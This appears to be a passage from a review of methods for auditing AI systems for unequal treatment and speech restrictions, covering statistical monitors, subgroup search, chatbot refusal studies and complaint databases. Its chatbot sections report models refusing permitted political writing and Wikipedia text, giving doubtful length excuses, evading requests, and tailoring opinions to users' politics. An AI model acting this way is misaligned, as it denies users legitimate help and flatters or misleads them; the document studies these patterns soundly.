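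The researchers tested the method on criminal justice and student data. With 1,000 labelled cases, they report errors in the estimated gap of 2.3 and 0.8 percentage points in their summary of results, but of less than half a point in their text. An error of 2.3 points would be tolerable for spotting a 17-point gap but would make a 5-point limit hard to enforce.

A bigger difficulty is that the owner has to announce its plans honestly. An update can also shift harm to different people without changing the overall gap. If a new version treats older women worse and younger women better, the gap between men and women may stay the same.

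### Searching for groups nobody thought to check

The monitors described so far compare groups chosen in advance. Few auditors would think to check a group as specific as the women aged 55 to 59 whom iTutorGroup allegedly rejected. An auditor can search for such groups instead, but testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing every week does.

Suppose an auditor has ten characteristics with four values each. That makes 40 groups defined by one characteristic, 720 by two and 7,680 by three, or 8,440 in total. If the tool is fair to all of them, testing each at the 5% level will still flag about 420. The Bonferroni correction would count a result only if chance would produce it less than once in about 170,000 tests, a threshold few small groups could meet.

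Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. The auditor accepts that some findings will be false but limits their expected share, for example to 5%. Another remedy is to pick the 20 groups with the worst results in one half of the records and test only those groups on the other half. Groups that looked bad by chance will mostly look normal in the new data, and the correction has to cover only 20 tests. But splitting the records leaves only half as many members of a small group in each half.

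Some search methods slice the data by combinations of features to find groups, such as part-time workers under 30, for which a model makes unusually large errors. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) compares Debelak's own method with one of these, SliceLine. At its default setting, SliceLine found none of the disparities in his main simulations. At a more sensitive setting, it flagged a group in 94% of simulated datasets of 100 people that contained no disparity, and in 3% of those with 1,000 people. Debelak chose the more sensitive setting for this rival to his method, and SliceLine's creators designed it for debugging models. Still, an auditor who treated its output as proof of discrimination could be badly wrong.

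Slicing also requires categories, so the auditor has to divide ages into bands. Debelak added errors to a model's predictions for everyone under 25 and then grouped ages by decade. With these bands, even his own method, FairTree, placed the break at 35 instead of 25.

### Growing a tree from the errors

When exact ages are available, FairTree sorts people from youngest to oldest, subtracts the average error from each person's error, and adds up the results in that order. If the errors are unrelated to age, the running total fluctuates around zero. If the model scores young people too low, the total moves steadily away from zero and then returns, and its furthest point marks the age at which the treatment changes. This is the same cumulative sum method as before, applied to people ordered by age instead of weeks ordered by date.

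The method divides the furthest point by *σ*√*n*, where *σ* is the typical spread of the errors and *n* is the number of people. For a single characteristic, a result above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose a program marks 400 essays, its errors have a spread of about 0.5 marks, and it gives the 100 youngest writers 0.3 marks too few. The average error is −0.075, so the total after the youngest 100 is about 100 × (−0.3 + 0.075) = −22.5. Dividing 22.5 by *σ*√*n*, which is slightly over 10, gives about 2.2, well above 1.358.

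FairTree repeats this for each characteristic, with a Bonferroni correction, and splits the data where the evidence is strongest. It then searches each part again, so the result is a tree of subgroups. It also distinguishes a model that consistently marks a group too low from one that marks the group erratically. Erratic marking often means the developer needs more data about the group.

In simulations with no disparity, Debelak's preferred version of FairTree raised false alarms in 2% to 5% of datasets. Among 500 people, it detected a moderate disparity 91% of the time when the affected group had 100 members, but only 32% of the time when the group had 50. It also sometimes attributed a disparity to the wrong characteristic. When the model penalised one essay topic that boys chose more often, FairTree always detected a problem but identified the cause correctly in only 66% of datasets. Auditors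 should treat the subgroups it identifies as needing further investigation.

### Clusters in chest X-rays

Methods that use slices or trees need a table of characteristics, which an image or a post may not have. Clustering instead groups items with similar learned representations, the lists of numbers into which a model converts each image or text. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried this on 223,228 chest X-rays in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*.

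They trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart on 80% of the images. They then formed 15 clusters from another 10%, using representations from a general-purpose image model and the classifier's own predictions. They assigned the last 10%, 22,281 images, to these clusters and measured the classifier's performance in each cluster. Because the clusters were formed from different images, their boundaries could not simply follow chance errors in the test data.

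| | 15 discovered clusters | Groups from patient and image records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61–92% | 80–94% |
| Share of enlarged hearts detected | 10–98% | 39–60% |

In 7 of the 15 clusters, the share of enlarged hearts detected differed significantly from the share in the remaining images, even after a Bonferroni correction. The researchers conclude that clustering reveals larger disparities than the usual breakdown by sex, age or race.

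That comparison is partly unfair, because the clusters depend on the classifier's own predictions. In the worst cluster, the classifier called almost every image positive, including 98% of those from patients without an enlarged heart. Its 61% accuracy there just reflects the share of patients who had one. Any imperfect classifier will look bad on a cluster made up largely of its own positive predictions, and a hospital can't treat that cluster as a type of patient.

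Other clusters are more informative. In one that contained many men with a high body mass index, the classifier found only about 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. The 10% figure has a margin of error of 10 points, but a hospital could reasonably have a specialist check such patients. Another cluster with poor results contained many pacemakers, which nobody had labelled in most of the images. Retraining the classifier to do better on this cluster raised its balanced accuracy on pacemaker images from 70.0% to 73.2%. The researchers measured this gain on only 200 labelled images, so it may be due to chance.

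Bissoto and colleagues tried to explain the clusters by comparing them with the patient and image records, controlling the false discovery rate, but some remained unexplained. Two clusters had similar profiles, with many tubes and other support devices, but the classifier detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. In a separate check, the researchers added two artificial marks to the images, and the method recovered all four combinations. They had made these marks strongly predictive of disease, so subtler patterns would be harder to find.

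Clustering does not require recording patients' race or religion, which avoids some of the privacy problem. But without such records, a hospital that finds a badly served cluster cannot tell whether most of the patients in it share a protected characteristic.

### Harms that raise no alarm

A monitor that looks for decline since release cannot detect a disparity that was there from the start. It also never raises an alarm for a steady gap just below the allowance. With an allowance of 3 points, a permanent gap of 2.9 points keeps the score at zero, even though about 2,900 fewer people succeed for every 100,000 applicants from the disadvantaged group than would at the other group's rate. Gaps can also cancel out, as when one branch of a company favours men and another favours women by the same amount. A search by branch would find these gaps, but only if the data included the branch.

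None of these methods covers people who never enter the data. Someone who did not see a job advertisement, or gave up at a form that a screen reader could not handle, is not counted in the selection rate. The methods for error rates suit predictions that later prove right or wrong. Dolin and colleagues deliberately leave out chatbots, for which there is often no single correct answer.

Comparing groups also cannot reveal a restriction that falls on everyone equally. If a platform's filter starts removing half of all posts about a strike, whoever wrote them, the gap between groups stays at zero. The platform could run a cumulative sum on the removal rate for each topic and would soon see the jump. But a wave of threats against strikers would also raise the rate, so someone would still have to read a sample of the removed posts.

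## Testing chatbots from outside for speech restrictions

Nobody outside a chatbot company has a record of what its chatbot refused to write, so researchers have to ask the questions themselves and save the answers. They can't find out how a model would have answered a question last month if nobody asked it then.

Testers typically start with a list of subjects and a fixed prompt for each, so that changes in wording cannot explain differences in the answers. They send each prompt several times because chatbots choose their words partly at random. They decide which answers count as refusals, compare refusal rates between subjects, models or languages, and run the same prompts again later.

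If a model refuses a prompt half the time, one request this week and one next week will give different results half the time, even if the model has not changed. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) recommends sending each prompt 15 to 25 times. Even 20 requests leave a margin of error of about 22 percentage points for a prompt like this one, so testers also need many prompts on each subject.

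### Asking chatbots to repeat Wikipedia

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that runs such a test automatically and posts the results on a public website. Its creators chose 421 topics, 401 from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 20 from research on what Chinese censors suppress online. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, so any restriction is probably a response to the subject. They used the same version of each page throughout and also machine-translated the pages into Chinese.

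Every two weeks, the system sent GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek the words "repeat after me:" followed by each page. It counted a response as a refusal if the response contained an error code or a phrase from a list, such as "I can't repeat". Once a week, it ran the pages through OpenAI's separate moderation filter. The table shows the results for summer 2025.

| System | All pages refused or flagged | Pages on sensitive Chinese topics refused or flagged |
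|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

DeepSeek's refusals were also very consistent. In English, there were only 7 pages that it refused in one run and repeated in another, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek often returned the same error message, "Content Exists Risk", which suggests that a separate filter was responsible. Of the flags from OpenAI's filter, 81.5% were for violence. One flag was for a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

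GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals, and GPT-5 in 5.2%. The researchers doubted this explanation. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long, but it had repeated longer pages more than 380 times in the data. From mid-August, when a model refused a page as too long, the researchers cut the page to 19,000 characters and tried again. They counted a refusal only if the model refused the shorter text too.

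Dai and colleagues say GPT-5's lower refusal rate confirms OpenAI's statement that it refuses less, but refusals blamed on length account for nearly all of the difference from GPT-4.1. Without them, the rates would be about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. Those refusals may also explain why GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about US political figures, since famous politicians tend to have long Wikipedia pages.

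The task is also unnatural, since few people ask a chatbot to copy out an encyclopedia page. A model that won't copy a page about abortion may still answer questions about it. Some refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying. The task's advantage is that the researchers know exactly what text they asked for, which is rarely possible with an open question.

### Sudden rises on Israel and abortion

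AI Watchman recorded two rises in refusals that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, during Gaza ceasefire talks, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no such rise. Around September 2, while legislators in Texas were debating a bill against mailing abortion pills, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20%. GPT-4.1's rate for those pages reached 30% about a week later.

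Each topic had only about ten pages, so the percentage rise on Israel comes from roughly four pages and GPT-5's rise on abortion from two. GPT-5 gave inconsistent results on 62 pages over the summer, so a change on two is not unusual. With hundreds of topics, the rates for a few will jump by chance in almost any run. The first GPT-4.1 run was also incomplete, with 2,650 requests instead of 3,774.

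To check the rise in refusals on abortion, the researchers sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page.

These results are good evidence that GPT-4.1 was refusing pages on abortion in September. They are weaker evidence that its behaviour had changed, because the researchers had not sent the pages 100 times in August. A model that refuses a page three times in four will repeat it one time in four, so a single earlier success may have been luck. Dai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased.

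Metaxa, who helped create AI Watchman, and Engler have since reported that GPT-5's refusals on abortion returned to their earlier level a week later. That fits chance or a brief experiment by OpenAI better than a lasting policy change in response to the Texas bill, which passed. They also describe the rise in refusals on Israel more cautiously, saying it "may have" happened, and say that such timing cannot prove a cause.

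More repetition would settle many of these doubts, but it is expensive. The researchers estimate that running the test weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in fees. Sending every prompt 20 times would raise this to about $224,000 to $286,000. It would be cheaper to send most pages once and a small fixed sample 20 times in every run. A sudden rise in that sample could then be compared with a reliable earlier figure.

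### Flyers and poems about ten governments

The Oversight Board's researchers gave models more natural tasks in March 2026. They chose five jurisdictions that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each jurisdiction, they picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. For every target, they asked for a critical protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions and two texts that justified or satirised violence.

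The researchers sent each prompt five times to ten models from six companies, for a total of 14,000 requests. Technical failures reduced the number of responses to 13,524. To classify these, they labelled 1,090 responses by hand and used them to refine seven automatic classifiers, one for each kind of request.

The models refused to write 14% of the flyers and poems about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. For China alone, the figure was 45% (Calvert, *Chilling Political Dissent*, 2026).

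Classification errors cannot explain the gap. In a separate check of 390 responses, the classifiers agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. They missed 5 of 206 refusals and wrongly counted 5 of 184 other responses as refusals. If those error rates apply to the flyers and poems, the true refusal rates would be about 12% and 33%.

The averages conceal large differences between models. The table gives the eight whose refusal rates the Board states in its text.

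| Model | Flyers and poems refused, permissive jurisdictions | Flyers and poems refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Two models from the same company, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, behaved quite differently, so a result for one does not carry over to the other.

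Whether a jurisdiction was permissive or restrictive made no significant difference to the other kinds of request. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups. They refused 94% of the requests involving violence for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones, though rates that high leave little room for a difference. Grok 4 Fast was an exception, refusing 61% of these requests for permissive jurisdictions and 89% for restrictive ones. Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote every flyer and poem, was among the models most reluctant to give opinions. It also justified violence against the authorities 46% of the time, more often than any other model.

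When models did give opinions, they more often advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions. Of those 232 answers, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 for permissive jurisdictions.

Taiwan does not fit the main pattern. The Board counted it as permissive, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for flyers and poems about Taiwan, compared with an average of 7.5% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 82.5% and 47.5%. (The Board's table of these results appears to list several Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI figures under the wrong models, but Sonnet's figures agree with the text.)

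Turkey is the opposite exception. It enforces laws against criticizing its president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against him by name. Models that simply applied each country's speech laws would have refused the flyers about Turkey and written those about Taiwan. Some models may instead be reacting to how sensitive a subject appears in their training data, which would make the dispute between China and Taiwan a likely trigger for refusals.

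The study also has only five jurisdictions in each group. The researchers chose well-known examples of restrictive states, so the results may not hold for others. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, they estimate that the odds of refusal are 8.6 times higher for restrictive jurisdictions, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 27. Sending the same prompts more often would do little to narrow that interval, because the number of jurisdictions would stay the same.

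All the prompts were in English, so a model's weaker command of Thai or Khmer didn't affect the comparison. But the study can't show how the models respond when people in Thailand or Cambodia ask in their own languages. The researchers also told every model to "follow the user's instructions exactly", which may have made refusals rarer.

The Associated Press asked several AI companies to respond to the study, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026). No detailed reply appears to be public. The companies could help explain the results by disclosing whether they gave their models instructions about particular countries or leaders.

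### What counts as a refusal

When the Board's researchers asked for a yes-or-no opinion, they counted a balanced answer with no verdict as a refusal. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the model did what the user asked. But a single refusal rate that combined these answers with refusals to write a flyer would make a model that is only cautious about giving opinions appear to restrict users' speech.

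How testers count refusals can also change the result. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used 38 topics, with three invented users for each. Llama 4 Maverick refused all three users on 3 topics (7.9%), but it refused in 29.8% of individual conversations because it often refused one user and answered another on the same topic. When the users argued a position instead of asking the model for one, every model's refusal rate fell to 1% or less. A test with only direct questions could therefore overstate how often models refuse in ordinary arguments.

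A list of refusal phrases is inexpensive to use and easy for others to check, but it can go out of date when developers release a new model. Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. Such lists also miss evasions, such as changing the subject or repeating a government's position. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives this as a reason to use a language model as the judge. A language model can recognise evasions in unfamiliar wording, but it also makes mistakes, so researchers need to compare its decisions with people's, as the Board did.

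### Paired prompts for political even-handedness

Developers have mostly tested whether a chatbot favours one side in domestic politics, which is a different problem. In a paired-prompt test, the tester makes the same kind of request from two opposing political positions, for instance by asking for a persuasive essay on Republican healthcare policy and another on Democratic policy. This is a matched-pair test that varies the viewpoint instead of a name.

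Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A pair counted as even-handed if both answers were helpful and had similar depth and evidence. The grader also recorded refusals and whether an answer acknowledged opposing views. Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests, Claude Opus 4.1 5% and Llama 4 Maverick 9%.

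*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models using Anthropic's public set of prompts. The table compares the two sets of scores.

| Company | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test, November 2025 | Even-handedness in Phan and colleagues' test, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% |
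| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95% | Claude Opus 4.7: 90% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% |

Small differences between the columns mean little, because Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the grader. Grok's 43-point drop is harder to dismiss, though different settings may explain part of it.

Anthropic used Sonnet 4.5 to grade models including Sonnet 4.5 itself, which invites suspicion, but it also checked some of the results with other graders. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed with one another on only 85%. But two graders can agree and both be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, which scored 66% in the main test.

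OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, with five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader scores each answer from 0 (best) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models such as o3 and GPT-4o, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 and 0.107. Refusals were rare. Strongly worded liberal prompts made the answers more biased than strongly worded conservative prompts did.

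OpenAI's prompts on the same topic ask different questions, so they are not true pairs. On motherhood, for example, the neutral prompt is "Are young moms happy?", while the most conservative one asks why young women are "brainwashed" into thinking children are a curse. Because these questions need different answers, OpenAI grades each answer against the company's own standard of objectivity instead of comparing the answers with one another. The validity of the scores therefore depends on that standard.

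The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of political responses could show signs of bias.

Both companies tested mainly American politics, and their results may not carry over to other countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests in Anthropic's test but 59% of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and poems about restrictive jurisdictions. Anthropic gave the model the system instructions from its own app, which call for even-handedness, and the Board did not. The tasks also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the instructions.

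### Users who reveal their politics

Anthropic's test stops after one answer and gives the model no information about the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used 7,500 longer conversations with six systems to test whether the user's politics affect the answers. Each scripted user first revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. An answer that took no position counted as a refusal.

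On abortion, GPT took a position that matched each user's. Google's Gemma never took a position. Claude took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users, though it didn't simply agree with them, and almost never with anyone else. Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. All six systems adapted to the user's opinion on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so all of them were able to take sides.

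Timoneda also compared two versions of Grok. Grok 4.3 no longer agreed with liberal users on abortion but still agreed with conservative ones. The average position of its answers stayed about the same, so a test that reported only the average would have missed the change.

The study shows unequal treatment more clearly than a restriction on speech. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced answers on contested subjects, and Timoneda counts such answers as refusals. But a company that wants balance has little reason to apply it more strictly to liberals than to strong conservatives.

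### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Counting refusals does not detect bias in the answers a chatbot gives. In the Oversight Board's study, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered all 60 requests for an opinion about China's authorities, so a refusal count would find no restriction, but all 60 answers favoured the authorities. DeepSeek-R1 gave favourable answers 84% of the time for China and 2% for Turkey. Comparing how favourable a model's answers are to different governments can reveal such bias, although some of the difference may be warranted because some governments deserve more criticism than others.

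AI Watchman's regular counts also leave out answers that evade a request without refusing it. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat text about Taiwan, it sometimes wrote its own passage instead, calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". GPT models sometimes agreed to repeat a page and then stopped partway through. OpenAI has been replacing outright refusals with partial answers and summaries, so a falling refusal rate may mean only that restrictions have become harder to detect.

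The "repeat after me" task is well suited to finding omissions because the researchers already have the full text. A program could compare each reply with the original and list the missing sentences. Dai and colleagues developed classifiers for evasive answers but left them out of the regular runs because people still had to check hundreds of responses by hand.

For open-ended questions, testers could write a checklist of facts before they see any answers. Suppose historians list ten essential facts about each of two massacres, and a model mentions nine about one and four about the other. The gap might come from censorship or from a shortage of material in the training data. If other models mention eight or nine facts about both, a general shortage becomes less likely. The historians would still have to agree on which facts are essential. The test should also set the same length for every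 answer, because shorter answers leave more out.

Phan and colleagues measured slant by comparing a chatbot's answers about opposing subjects, such as gun control and gun rights. They used a language model to check the answers for 38 slanting techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side. They scored each pair for "sentiment consistency", where a higher percentage means more equal treatment. GPT-5.5 scored 38% on this measure, but 90% for even-handedness on Anthropic's prompts. In one example, GPT-5.5 gave a long critique of Christianity but declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered a narrower critique instead.

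The low score is convincing evidence that a model can help both sides and still write about them differently. It is a less reliable measure of bias because the subjects in a pair are not equivalent. Accurate critiques of Ronald Reagan and Barack Obama, for example, should differ in more than the names.

Their second score, "helpfulness consistency", is the average of the judge's ratings of individual answers, so a model that helped one side fully and the other not at all would score the same as one that helped both sides halfway. Reporting an average for each side would fix this.

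### What a developer interface leaves out

Most of these tests use the developer's API because it lets testers choose the exact model version and send thousands of prompts. The company's app may give different results because it can add system instructions, web search and filters. Earlier tests found stricter moderation on chatbots' web pages than through their APIs. Dai and colleagues approximated ChatGPT by counting a page as refused if either the GPT model or OpenAI's moderation filter rejected it. This is a sensible guess, but they could not confirm that ChatGPT combines the two this way.

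System instructions can also distort comparisons between companies. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system instructions but GPT-5 and Gemini without them, and found that these instructions can noticeably change a model's even-handedness. ChatGPT may therefore have been more or less even-handed for its users than GPT-5's score of 89% suggests. Businesses that build products on Claude need not follow Anthropic's standards of even-handedness, so a good score for Claude's own app does not show that those products are even-handed.

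Memory makes the difference between the API and the app larger. An API test usually starts with a blank history, whereas a regular user's chatbot may have stored their job, location and past conversations. Metaxa and Engler add that a phone may run a smaller model than the one in the company's data centre. Testers could send a small sample of the same prompts through the app, using some new accounts and some with a history, and check whether the API results still hold.

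That kind of testing is slower, and Metaxa and Engler warn that some AI companies may take legal action against researchers, as social media companies have done. They ask legislators to protect people who test chatbots in the public interest.

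## What complaints, appeals and incident reports reveal

Outside testers find only the problems they think to look for. People who use a system every day may run into others, but one person can rarely tell bad luck from discrimination. For example, the hiring tool that selects 30% of applicants from group A and 21% from group B rejects 79 of every 100 applicants from group B. At group A's rate, it would still have rejected 70 of them. About eight in nine of the rejected applicants from group B would therefore have been rejected anyway, and they can't tell from a rejection letter whether they are among the rest.

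Someone who collected all the letters could see the gap. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a database where people report bad experiences with one particular system, much as patients and doctors in the United States report possible side effects of vaccines. (This is not the team behind AI Watchman.)

### Comparing a group's reports with its share of users

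The operator of such a database first lists the groups to check, which may overlap, and finds each group's share of the system's users. The operator then chooses a factor, such as 1.5, by which a group's share of the reports must exceed its share of the users. Each new report updates a separate test for every group, and the operator flags a group when its test passes a threshold.

One version uses the betting method described earlier, but here the gambler bets that the group sends too many reports. After each report,

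new wealth = old wealth × (1 + *λ*(*x* − *km*))

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if not, *m* is the group's share of users, *k* is the chosen factor and *λ* is the stake, between 0 and 1. Suppose the group makes up 10% of users and the factor is 1.5, so *km* is 0.15. With a stake of 0.78, a report from the group raises the gambler's wealth by about 66%, and any other report lowers it by about 12%. If the group sends 25% of the reports, wealth typically reaches 20 after about 90 reports.

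Checking 20 groups at once requires raising the threshold from 20 to 400 to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. This doubles the wait to about 180 reports. With 400 groups the wait would be about 270 reports, so each added group lengthens it by less than the one before.

### From too many reports to too much harm

A group may send many reports because it suffers more harm or because its members complain more readily. The researchers separate the two with a ratio that divides a group's reports, true or false, by the number of its members who were actually harmed. A group's reports per member equal its rate of harm multiplied by this ratio. Comparing the group with the average user gives

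relative risk = (share of reports / share of users) ÷ (group's reports per harm / average reports per harm)

Suppose no group sends more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm. If a group's share of the reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the users, its members' risk of harm is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

Suppose a system has 10,000 users and harms 800 of them, and the database receives 400 reports, or one for every two harms. A group of 1,000 of these users sends 70 of the reports (17.5%). If its members send at most 0.625 reports per harm, the system must have harmed at least 112 of them, or 11.2% of the group, compared with 8% of all users.

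The operator can also estimate the rate of harm itself, with different assumptions. Suppose the group's unharmed members report as often as the average user, and its harmed members report twice as often. If the group then sends 1.5 times its expected share of the reports, the system must have harmed half of the group. Both calculations are only as accurate as their assumptions about who reports, and the reports alone cannot confirm those assumptions.

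### Heart inflammation and home loans

The researchers first tried the method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by sex and age and set the factor at 2. They then ran the betting test on the reports in the order they had arrived in 2021. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Later studies confirmed that young men face the highest risk.

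The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which illness to look for. An operator testing every reported symptom would have needed a stricter threshold. The researchers also had to estimate how many vaccinated people were young men, by multiplying the share who were young by the share who were male.

For mortgages, they simulated the reports using 2019 records from three of the largest US lenders. They counted it as harm when a lender turned down someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They checked 115 groups defined by race, sex and age, and varied which rejected applicants were likely to complain. The table shows the betting test's results, averaged over 100 runs. Risk is the flagged group's true rate of harm divided by the average rate.

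| Who reports | Reports before the first flag, factor 1.2 | Risk of flagged group | Reports before the first flag, factor 1.8 | Risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone rejected | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups whose risk was actually higher, even when most complaints came from people whom lenders had better reasons to reject. The mathematics did not guarantee this, because in the three patterns the group that complained most readily sent 1.4, 2.3 and 2.7 times the average number of reports per harm, all above 1.25. With a ratio of 2.7, a factor of 1.8 guarantees only that a group's risk is at least two-thirds of the average, which is not evidence of extra harm.

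A faster test with only an approximate guarantee can flag groups incorrectly. With a factor of 1.6 and complaints mostly from people with poor finances, the groups it flagged first had an average risk of only 1.05. Even a correctly flagged group may not have suffered discrimination, since applicants with equally healthy debt ratios can have different credit histories.

### How reports can mislead

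Under-reporting is probably a worse problem than exaggeration. A group that suffers harm at twice the average rate but is half as likely to report each harm will send its expected share of reports, so the test will not flag it. People who don't know that software made a decision, or who distrust the organisation collecting reports, could easily under-report in this way.

The operator also needs to know who uses the system. Stein and Dunlop noted in 2024 that AI companies disclosed little about their users, partly for privacy and competitive reasons. If an operator believes that a group makes up 10% of a chatbot's users when the true figure is 17.5%, the group will seem to send 1.75 times its expected share of reports even if its members suffer no more harm than other users.

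An organised campaign can have the same effect. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and sends 40 of the first 400 reports. If a campaign persuades 37 more of its members to report, the group's share of reports rises to 17.6%, or 1.76 times the expected 10%. The 5% limit on false alarms does not prevent this, because the group really does send more than its expected share of reports.

Organised complaints can be accurate. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes disputes that three civil-society groups filed in bulk, mostly about hate speech that platforms had left up. The Centre, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions, disagreed with the platform in 68% of the more than 1,000 cases it examined. However, the number of complaints depended on how much time the groups spent filing them.

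The operator should treat a flagged group as a reason to audit the system. The operator could also survey a random sample of users, including people who never complained, to learn how readily each group reports harm.

### Catalogues of incidents in the news

The term "incident database" often refers to a catalogue of AI failures that reached the news. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that uses AI to summarise and classify news coverage. One entry, *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression*, covers the Oversight Board's July 2026 findings on chatbots. A second, *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics*, covers very similar findings.

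The first entry classifies the harm as "realized and ongoing", which is more than the study shows, because its researchers wrote all the requests. Ordinary users may well get the same refusals, but neither the study nor the catalogue counts these cases, so two entries could correspond to a handful of affected users or to millions.

Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from a catalogue of incidents, because it does not record how many people used the systems without trouble. It also cannot show whether one subgroup suffers more than another, or whether a problem is growing, since more news coverage produces more entries. Dai, Gradu and colleagues explicitly exclude these catalogues from their method. Auditors can still use them for ideas about what to test.

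### Why successful appeals do not give the error rate

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires social media platforms to let users appeal the removal of their posts and to publish the outcomes. In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

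If 30% of appealed moderation decisions are reversed, the error rate across all decisions may be higher or lower, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal 30 of the wrongful removals and 45 of the correct ones, and the platform decides every appeal correctly. It reverses 30 of 75 decisions, or 40%, although only 10% of its removals were wrong. If the platform then hides the appeal button, and users appeal only 10 of the wrongful removals but still appeal 45 of the correct ones, the reversal rate falls to about 18% while the error rate stays at 10%.

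A table in Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers ordinary posts, not advertisements, that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Complaints | Restored after a complaint | Restored, as a share of complaints | Restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% | 2.5% |
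| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% | 7.6% |
| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% | 3.3% |

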